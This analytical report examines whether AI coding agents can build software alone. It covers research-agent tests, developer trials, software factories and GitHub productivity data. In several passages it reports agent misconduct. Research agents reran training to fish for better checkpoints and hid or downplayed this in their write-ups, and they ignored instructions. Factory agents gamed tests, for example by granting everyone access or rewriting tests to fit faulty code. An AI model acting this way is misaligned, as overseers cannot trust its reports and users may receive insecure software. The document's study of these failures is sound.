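Older results on freelance work were far worse. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, most of them outside software. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues quoted a best score of 2.5% of projects automated, with 1.7% for GPT-5, which dates the figures to 2025. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. These scores are too old to describe current agents. But clients pay for a whole deliverable,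 and an agent that met two-thirds of the requirements on every project could still complete none of them.

### Strong engineering, weaker judgement

Two tests in 2026 gave agents entire AI research projects. Such research differs from making an online shop, but both require someone to decide what would count as a good result, notice when an approach isn't working and start again. The tests are useful because they separate those decisions from the programming.

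In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for computing, and access to the web, but they couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them. The researchers who had written the two unpublished papers, and had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

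The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but they tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the paper's length limit.

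The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds the agents' own reviewing never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that human graders later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and submitted the papers anyway. An AI-only software factory depends on agents fixing the underlying problem after a failed check, and these agents did that poorly even though the checking worked reasonably well.

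Both agents also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours left, even though their papers hadn't met their own standard. Cheaper tokens wouldn't have helped, because the agents stopped before using the budget they had.

Kirgis and colleagues can't give a reliable failure rate, because they had only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all the same failures, so they probably weren't caused by a quirk of one model or one set of tools.

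*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) used a measurable target instead of human graders. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

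Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make random variation look like progress. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

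Such reruns make automatic checks less reliable. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Software teams face a similar problem with "flaky" tests, which pass or fail at random on the same code. An agent that keeps rerunning such a test until it passes will meet the rule for release without having fixed anything. A record of every attempt would expose this, and a second system could check the record, so the checking isn't necessarily a job for a person, although somebody has to think of this safeguard first.

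Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, which made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model's result still fell short of the original, so having the idea wasn't the only difficulty. Carrying out a known method on a fixed codebase is also engineering, so these results somewhat qualify the conclusion that agents are strong at engineering. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far lower.

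### Developers with and without AI

None of these tests of agents alone measures what an engineer would have added, and the best-known trials with professional developers don't measure what an agent would have done alone. METR (2026), the organisation that measures time horizons, describes two of these trials, both with experienced programmers working on open-source projects they already knew. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one, and the developers recorded how long each took.

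With the tools of February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer). In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

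METR regards the later figures as unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. AI probably saves the most time on the tasks and for the people missing from the data, so the true speedup is likely larger than the estimates.

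Timing became difficult as well, because some developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a developer runs agents on three jobs at once and finishes them all in 90 minutes. Each job took 90 minutes by the clock, but only 30 minutes of the developer's time. If each would have taken an hour by hand, AI made the developer either 50% slower or twice as fast, depending on which figure is recorded. Some participants also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Comparing hours does not measure these differences.

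Even perfect data from these trials couldn't show synergy, because METR never gave the same jobs to an agent alone. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 82 with it, and an agent alone would have produced a version in 15. If the project's maintainers would have accepted that version, most of the developer's 82 minutes were unnecessary. If it would have broken the project, the developer's work made the change usable. The trial would record the same 18% saving in both cases.

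Studies of entire companies also don't show what agents could have done alone. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

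In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier agents. The choice was between having fewer colleagues and losing those agents, and nobody asked how the agents would do with no team at all.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would give the same kinds of task to agents alone, agents with a reviewer, and agents with an engineer steering them. The experimenters would draw the tasks at random from the backlogs of real projects, before anyone had tried them with an agent. That would avoid both CentaurEval's filter and the developers' habit of holding tasks back from METR.

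| Arrangement | What the person does after setting the goal | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | Nothing | The baseline |
| Agents with a reviewer | Reads each finished pull request and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes | The value of review |
| Agents with a steering engineer | Discusses the plan, corrects the agents as they work, then reviews the result | The value of steering on top of review |

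All three arrangements allow AI, so METR's trouble finding developers willing to work without it should mostly disappear. A full test of synergy would need a fourth group, of people without AI. That group could be small, since a firm choosing between a human-AI team and agents alone doesn't need to know how well people do without AI.

Experimenters should give the agents working alone two budgets, one with the same number of tokens as the teams and one with the same amount of money as the teams spend in total, including wages. They would also need to make sure that the agents use the larger budget sensibly, given what happened with the two research papers.

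On the day of release, evaluators could count the hours, the spending and the hidden tests passed. They would need months to learn how many faults customers ran into, whether an attacker found a way in, how many changes had to be undone, and how much the state of the code slowed the next change. People who judge quality shouldn't know which arrangement produced the work.

If all three arrangements share a codebase, a mess left by one will slow down the others, so each project would need three separate copies that develop independently. An online shop could send a third of its customers to each copy, much as websites already do when they test two versions of a page. The shop would have to be willing to run code that nobody had read, so the experiment would probably have to start with software where a failure does little harm. Its results might not carry over to payments or medical records.

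It would also have to be large. A standard approximation for the number of changes needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of changes that turn out to be faulty. If agents alone had faults in 4% of changes and a team in 1%, each group would need about 420 changes, or some 1,260 in all. That is half as many again as the tasks in METR's second trial. If the rates were 2% and 1%, each group would need about 2,300. Faults also tend to cluster in the same badly written parts of a codebase, which pushes the numbers up further, and a handful of projects with three copies each wouldn't be enough to tell a bad arrangement from bad luck.

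The agents would be out of date by the time the scores were in. The completion rate that OpenAI estimated for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR staff Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure even for agents alone. The experimenters would have to repeat the experiment with each generation of agents, using new tasks from the same projects, to see whether the gap between the teams and the agents alone was closing.

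## How is software made when nobody reads the code?

A few companies already let agents build software alone. One is StrongDM, whose products control employees' access to a firm's computer systems. In July 2025 its co-founder Justin McCarthy started a team with two colleagues, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, and within the first hour they agreed not to touch the code themselves. The team bans human review of code, and McCarthy (2026) also states in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that "Code must not be written by humans".

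McCarthy traces the idea to a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 released in October 2024. Earlier models accumulated mistakes over a long job until the program no longer worked, but he found that with this version, correct work began to build on itself.

### StrongDM's factory, step by step

People start by writing a specification, sometimes in great detail. Willison noted that StrongDM published Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, as three text files that describe the program and contain no code. Anyone who wants Attractor gives the files to a coding agent, which builds a copy.

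Agents then write the code, run it and revise it. This made little progress until the team added tests, which the agents then found ways around. If a test only checks that a function returns "true" for one permitted user, an agent can pass it by writing a function that returns "true" for everybody, which would let everyone into a product that controls access. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its faulty code if both are in the same codebase.

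The team therefore began to judge the software by scenarios, which describe what a user does from beginning to end. It often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. McCarthy compares them to the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training to test a model on something new. In a scenario for this kind of product, a new accountant might ask for access to a spreadsheet, get it once a manager agrees, and lose it on leaving the company.

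Much of StrongDM's software itself contains language models, so it can behave differently each time it runs, and a scenario may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Simulated users go through the scenarios again and again while a language model judges the results. The factory's score, which the team calls satisfaction, is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed.

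An average like this can hide a serious fault. If a factory runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and one scenario fails every time, satisfaction can still be 98%. That may be fine if the fault affects changing a profile picture, but not if it lets the accountant keep access after leaving. McCarthy doesn't say what score a release needs or whether some scenarios have to succeed every time.

The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour, which would quickly run into usage limits and abuse detection on the real Slack or on Okta, a service that manages employees' log-ins. So the team had agents build working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. As Willison understood it, the agents received each service's public documentation and produced a small program that imitated the service. Programs usually connect to a service like Slack through a published code library.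 Taylor explained that the team kept the copies faithful by aiming for the most popular of these libraries to work perfectly with them.

The copies also let the team simulate failures that it couldn't safely cause in a live service. But they are useful only while they behave like the originals, which their owners can change at any time.

McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the methods interest him far less at that price. For an engineer who earns $60 an hour, or $480 for an eight-hour day, a firm following this advice would spend about twice as much on tokens as on pay. McCarthy doesn't say what a finished feature costs or how much of the money is spent on simulated users.

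### The work that people still do

Three people still worked in StrongDM's factory. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* lists their work as designing specifications, curating scenarios and watching the scores. StrongDM's *Factory* adds "systems-level correction" to that list, which presumably means changing the factory when it keeps producing the same bad result.

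A team at OpenAI built a product under a similar rule in the five months from late August 2025. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes about a million lines of code, none typed by a person. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's coding agent Codex through roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at the company have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

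People on the team may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing. So some changes came from AI alone and others from a human-AI team, but Lopopolo doesn't give the proportions. The codebase grew by nearly 700 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged a reported 3.5 pull requests a day, so reading everything would have meant over 2,300 lines a day for each engineer.

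The engineers spent their time supplying whatever the agents lacked. Codex couldn't use a decision that existed only in a chat thread, so they moved such decisions into the codebase. They tried putting all the instructions in one long file, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. A guide of about 100 lines, pointing to other documents, worked better. They also gave Codex a browser and the product's error logs. From a single prompt, Codex can now reproduce a reported bug, record a video of it, write a fix, record another video showing that the fix works, and merge the change. It calls in a person only when something requires judgement.

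Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave his agents more freedom. In early 2026 he had 16 of them, running Claude Opus 4.6, write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can carry out. Each agent picked its own next task and claimed it by writing a small file, so that no other agent would take it. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000, or about $1,400 a day. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

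Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. At one point, all 16 agents were stuck on the same fault in compiling Linux and kept overwriting each other's fixes. He wrote a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the new compiler, so each agent could search a different set.

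| Job | StrongDM | OpenAI's product | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | People | Carlini |
| Writing the code | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Reviewing the code | No person | Mostly agents; people may | Agents |
| Deciding what counts as working | People curate scenarios, and a model judges the runs | People turn users' feedback into criteria | Carlini, mostly with existing test suites |
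| Repairing the process when agents get stuck | People | People, who have Codex write the repair | Carlini |

### Writing the code and leading the work

Agents can write nearly all of a company's code while people still take part in producing it. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The prospectus also describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing Claude's work. It doesn't define a "contribution" or report how much of the code reaches users without a person changing it.

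Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the research and development AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from almost none in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts under close human direction. The two categories must overlap because they total more than 100%.

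Comparing the share of code with the share of work led shows that line counts are a poor measure of who is in charge, although the two shares have different totals because research and development includes much besides code. An engineer can reject a plan, redirect the agent twice and approve the result without typing any code, and Claude is credited with every line. Even the 26% would count as teamwork wherever a person approves the outcome. If people approved all the work, Anthropic would have no AI-only production even if Claude wrote 100% of the code.

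### Can agents check each other's work?

Willison says the most consequential question in software development is how anyone can prove that a program works when agents write both the program and its tests. The worry is that similar models will make the same mistake in both. Suppose the online shop's specification says that customers can reset their passwords by e-mail but omits the rule that wholesale customers must telephone. The agent builds a reset page for all customers. A model writing tests from the same sentence will check that the page works for all customers, so every test will pass despite the missing rule.

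Suppose, for example, that the coding agent misreads the specification in 4% of changes. If a checking model made the same misreadings equally often but independently, both would be wrong together in only 0.16% of changes. If the checker instead shared half of the coding agent's misreadings, errors would get through in 2% of changes. Adding four more copies of the checker would hardly help, because whatever misled one would probably mislead them all.

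Hiding scenarios from the coding agents makes cheating harder, but the scenarios catch a misunderstanding only if whoever writes them knows something that the specification leaves out. A shop assistant who deals with wholesalers would probably think of the telephone rule, but a model generating scenarios from the specification has no way to know it. Hidden scenarios also become less reliable with reuse. Each time the agents revise their code after a failure, they learn a little about what the scenario requires, and after enough rounds they are fitting the code to it. StrongDM's agents revise until they "converge", so the team would need a steady supply of new scenarios to keep the test reliable.

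Another safeguard is to use a different model as the judge. This should help with errors peculiar to one model, but not with a rule that nobody wrote down. *From AI Code to Trusted Software*, by the software consultancy 8th Light, argues that a judge from a different model family doesn't share the author model's blind spots. That claim is too strong, since developers train the families on much of the same public text and both models read the same specification.

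Carlini had something better in GCC, which other people had written and which was already known to work. Taylor applied the same principle by using public code libraries to test the copies of Slack and Okta. A firm replacing an old system could compare the new one with the old, but most new products have nothing to be compared with.

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that a program meets a precisely stated requirement for every possible input. A computer can check the proof, so the model that wrote it doesn't have to be trustworthy. A proof might establish that the shop's page never accepts a link more than an hour old. Somebody still has to state the right requirement. A proof that all customers can reset by e-mail would be valid even though that requirement is wrong for this shop.

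The shop could also release the page to a few customers, watch for trouble, and restore the old version if anything goes wrong. Real customers don't share the model's misunderstanding, so a wholesaler might complain on the first day. This works best for common faults whose effects are easy to undo. If a fault affects one reset in 1,000 and the trial covers 200 resets, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. And if a stranger has already got into somebody's account, restoring the old page won't undo the damage.

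Human reviewers miss faults too. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and the company's *When AI builds itself* estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. All the bugs studied had got past Anthropic's engineers, so the analysis couldn't count bugs that engineers catch and Claude misses. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code in question, so the result is good evidence that Claude catches some human mistakes, but little evidence of how well it catches its own.

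### Faults, security and upkeep

None of these accounts compares how often users ran into faults in unreviewed and reviewed code. They do describe some of what went wrong.

Near the end of the compiler project, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but the problem persisted. He also tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed. For example, one part of Linux's start-up code has to fit into 32 kilobytes on some processors, but the agents' compiler produced a version that took up more than 60, so it hands that part to GCC. The compiler's programs also run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

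Carlini considers the code reasonable but well below what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, also reviewed it and said it resembles "a competent textbook implementation", of the sort a strong team of undergraduates might write (quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*). That is impressive for two weeks' work, but a model can learn about compilers from textbooks, as people do, so an unusual product with no textbook would be a harder test.

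OpenAI's team had more trouble with untidy code than with code that didn't work. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Losing a fifth of the week matters little if Lopopolo's tenfold estimate is anywhere near right. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. But the team also often deals with unreliable tests by running them again, which lets some bad changes through by luck. Lopopolo defends this on the grounds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting slows the work too much. That is sensible for an internal tool but would be alarming in a payment system. He says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will remain over years.

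Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The company also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, but another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so the problem of shared errors applies here too. A firmer result came in April, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. So agents can also do upkeep that people would put off indefinitely, at least when an engineer has noticed that it needs doing.

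The evidence is thinnest on security, even though StrongDM makes security software. McCarthy gives no count of vulnerabilities and no results from anyone trying to break in, and Carlini didn't count the vulnerabilities in his compiler. Carlini, who used to look for vulnerabilities in companies' products for a living, calls it "a real concern" that programmers might deploy software they have never personally verified.

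The cost figures are incomplete as well. The compiler cost 20 cents a line in tokens, excluding Carlini's time and the labour of everyone who wrote the test suites. OpenAI has not published a token bill for its million lines. All three projects also started from scratch, with skilled engineers who had chosen to work this way, which is much easier than taking over an old codebase full of undocumented rules.

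### When nobody understands the program

Osmani argues that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it. He calls the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands "comprehension debt". An unread codebase can pass its tests for months while its design gets worse. AI developers train models on tasks with quick, clear results, he says, whereas the problems caused by a bad design may take months or years to appear. When something breaks that the agents can't fix, no person knows the program well enough to fix it.

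His main example is HumanLayer, a company co-founded by Dex Horthy, which ran an automated factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. The experiment ended in a major failure that people had to debug painstakingly by hand. ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory* reports that HumanLayer then brought people back and did much more planning of the product and its design before agents started work. PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* reports that Horthy has since argued that such factories can't succeed at scale, however much work goes into the tools and checks around a model.

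One failure can't support a claim that strong. Horthy also has an interest in the matter, since HumanLayer builds tools for people and agents to develop software together (Heavybit, *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*). OpenAI and Anthropic likewise sell the agents whose successes they describe. Osmani repeats Horthy's rule of thumb that an agent starts to lose track of its task after about 20 steps. That is hard to reconcile with Lopopolo's report that Codex regularly works on one task for six hours or more.

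A person also may not need to understand a program if an agent can. Carlini's agents started each session with no memory of the project and worked from notes from earlier sessions. Lopopolo's team arranges its code so that Codex can follow it, even where a person would choose a different style. If a later model can read a million lines and repair the design, the accumulated design problems may be easy to fix. HumanLayer's experience suggests that the models it used couldn't do this, but newer ones might.

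Understanding the product is useful for more than repairs, though. The people left in a factory write the specifications and decide which scenarios matter, and they will probably do both worse if they no longer know how the product works. Engineers can lose this understanding even when they still direct and review the work. One Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

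Osmani wants people to read earlier and more selectively. An engineer can check a 200-line plan before the agents start, instead of searching 2,000 lines of finished code for the decision behind them. He wants people to keep reading the code for log-ins, billing and anything that other companies' software depends on. Small, easily checked jobs can run unattended. Horthy describes one in which an agent fixes a single known bad pattern in the code each night and leaves a short pull request for the morning.

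## Why has much more code produced only slightly more software?

Reading even part of what agents write takes time, and most teams still expect a person to review a change, merge it with everyone else's work and decide when to release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, Microsoft's website for storing and sharing code. With all the AI tools in the study combined, developers made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of related changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

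### Matching developers with others a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on who used which tool and when. They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Asynchronous agents, such as the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, work on a task without the developer watching and then submit a pull request. A person normally reviews that pull request, so even these agents mostly work in human-AI teams.

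People often try a new tool just when they are about to do a lot of coding, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks. They chose controls from the earlier year because controls from the same year might have been using AI without leaving any public trace.

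Adopters may still have differed from their matches, because this wasn't a randomised experiment. To gauge the possible bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, came with a lasting 23% rise. Docker may have caused some of that rise, but even if it were all bias, most of the 109% rise for synchronous agents would remain.

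### From lines of code to releases

The table gives the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
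| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The increase shrinks at almost every step. The main exception is that asynchronous agents raised pull requests more than commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves. These agents can't release a project, so the total for releases includes only the other two effects.

The totals combine results from partly different groups of developers, so nobody measured a person going from no AI to all three generations. They also average each developer's percentage increase, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The total amount of code therefore probably grew by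 less than the headline figure.

Agents also tend to write wordy code, which inflates line counts. Demirer and colleagues reply that wordiness can't explain the drop from commits to releases. They add that the effect also shrinks for autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

The release figures have a different weakness, which is that they ignore how much each release contains. For each week, Demirer and colleagues counted how many of a developer's recent projects had put out at least one release. A project that puts three new features into its weekly release instead of one still counts the same, so some of the missing software may be in bigger releases. The estimates also vary a lot between tools. Releases rose 29% for Claude Code users, but the estimates for Codex and for Copilot's synchronous agent are close to zero.

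Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge quality only indirectly, by how much people used the software, and that they couldn't see software companies build for internal use. From public data, they could identify about a quarter of the people using GitHub's asynchronous agent, but they captured 73% of those people's use of it. At least one of the researchers has disclosed other relationships that may be relevant to the work.

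### More apps, but no more use

The app stores show a similar gap. Before agents became common, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month, compared with about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

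But total use of the new apps didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't even giving people a better choice of niche products, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that finds an audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number that find one still rises by a third. Still, the flat totals are evidence against the view that more code means proportionally more useful software.

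The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for apps than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. If attention is the limit, removing reviewers would mainly produce more apps that nobody opens. The data on agents also cover less than a year and a half, which is a short time for a new product to find its users.

### Queues for review

Demirer and colleagues infer from the shrinking effects that human work at later stages delays the software, but they didn't measure how long changes waited. Other research looks at review more directly, and most of it finds that reviewers are under strain.

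*Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests got no review. So agents seem to have made some reviews longer, while other changes go unreviewed.

Giving reviewers an AI assistant has not obviously helped. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden* (2026) examines projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. After adoption, the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the level in comparable projects, while those from bots kept rising.

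*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, 82% of whom had used AI to review code. Those who used it more didn't report less difficulty with reviewing. The tools may still help, since overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to turn to them. One interviewee had built a review agent because they were overloaded.

Not all the evidence points to longer queues. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents studied were merged faster on average than those from people, perhaps because the changes were smaller. Pull requests from four of the five also drew more comments. A fast merge could mean that the change was easy to check or that nobody checked it carefully.

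Companies that sell tools for managing software development report larger effects. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other firms, analysed 28 million runs. O'Reilly reports that activity rose 59%, but the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version from which teams usually make releases, fell 7%. Faros, which sells analytics, compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests* (2026) reports that median time in review rose 441.5% and pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%.

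Both companies benefit if customers worry about bottlenecks, and other things may have changed between the periods that Faros compared. But Faros (2026) reports that developers completed 66% more "epics", large pieces of work made up of many tasks. That is well above the 30% rise in releases on GitHub. Internal company software, which Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe, may therefore have benefited more, though Faros also found far more production incidents per pull request.

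### Why ten times the code adds so little

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain. Lines of code become files, files become commits, and so on up to releases. Each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. The output of a stage is

Y = [w·X^ρ + (1 − w)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

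where X is the material from the stage before, H is human effort and w is the weight on X. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily one input replaces the other. If it is above 1, plenty of code can make up for scarce review. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

The effect is easiest to see with one stage and equal weights. These numbers are only an illustration, and everything starts at 1:

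Y = (0.5·X^−3 + 0.5·H^−3)^(−1/3).

| Code (X) | Human effort (H) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and unlimited code adds only a few hundredths of a percentage point more. Once code has grown tenfold, almost the only way to get more output is to add human effort.

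In Demirer and colleagues' fitted model, X has a weight of 0.75, so unlimited input could raise the output of a single stage by 59%. But code has to pass through five more stages to become a release, and the gain shrinks at each one, so unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, more than the model allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues attribute such gaps to agents also helping at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. If they are right, the human limit should loosen even in teams as agents take on more of the later work.

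The estimate of 0.25 is also rough. It comes only from autocomplete users in 2022, and it assumes the same weights and elasticity at every stage. The model holds human effort at the later stages constant, although a developer who saves three hours of typing can spend some of that time on review. Demirer and colleagues call the model "highly stylized" and don't claim to have identified the true production function.

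### Weak links and O-rings

Economists call a step that limits the whole process a weak link. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory* describes production as a series of steps that all have to go well. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the simplest version, the quality of the product is the quality of each step multiplied together. If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 99% of the time, about 90% of the products are good. If one of those steps goes right only half the time, the figure falls to 46%, and perfecting the other nine would raise it only to 50%.

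*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the weak-link idea to economic growth. In its formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − s). If writing code were 30% of what a firm spends on software, unlimited free code would raise its software output by at most 43%. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

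Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that workers can shift their time to the tasks that aren't automated. If an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between four tasks and agents take over two, the engineer has four hours instead of two for each remaining task and can do it better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, better work on those two also makes the agents' work more valuable. Workers' pay can therefore rise while automation is only partial.

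### Keep the people or remove the stage?

People draw opposite conclusions from a human bottleneck. Some conclude that people remain essential because their work limits output. In the illustration, doubling human effort raised output by 21% when code was scarce, but almost exactly doubled it once there was ten times as much code. A firm that believes this will move engineers to the slow stages. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests shifting resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software, while using AI to cut red tape such as approvals.

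The other conclusion is that a firm should try to remove the human stage, and that doing so becomes more valuable as agents improve. A team produces 1.26 units of software whether it has ten times the code or 100 times. Suppose a process without people had X times the code and could turn a share q of it into software as good as the team's. It would produce q × X units and overtake the team once q exceeded 1.26/X, which is 12.6% with ten times the code and 1.26% with 100 times.

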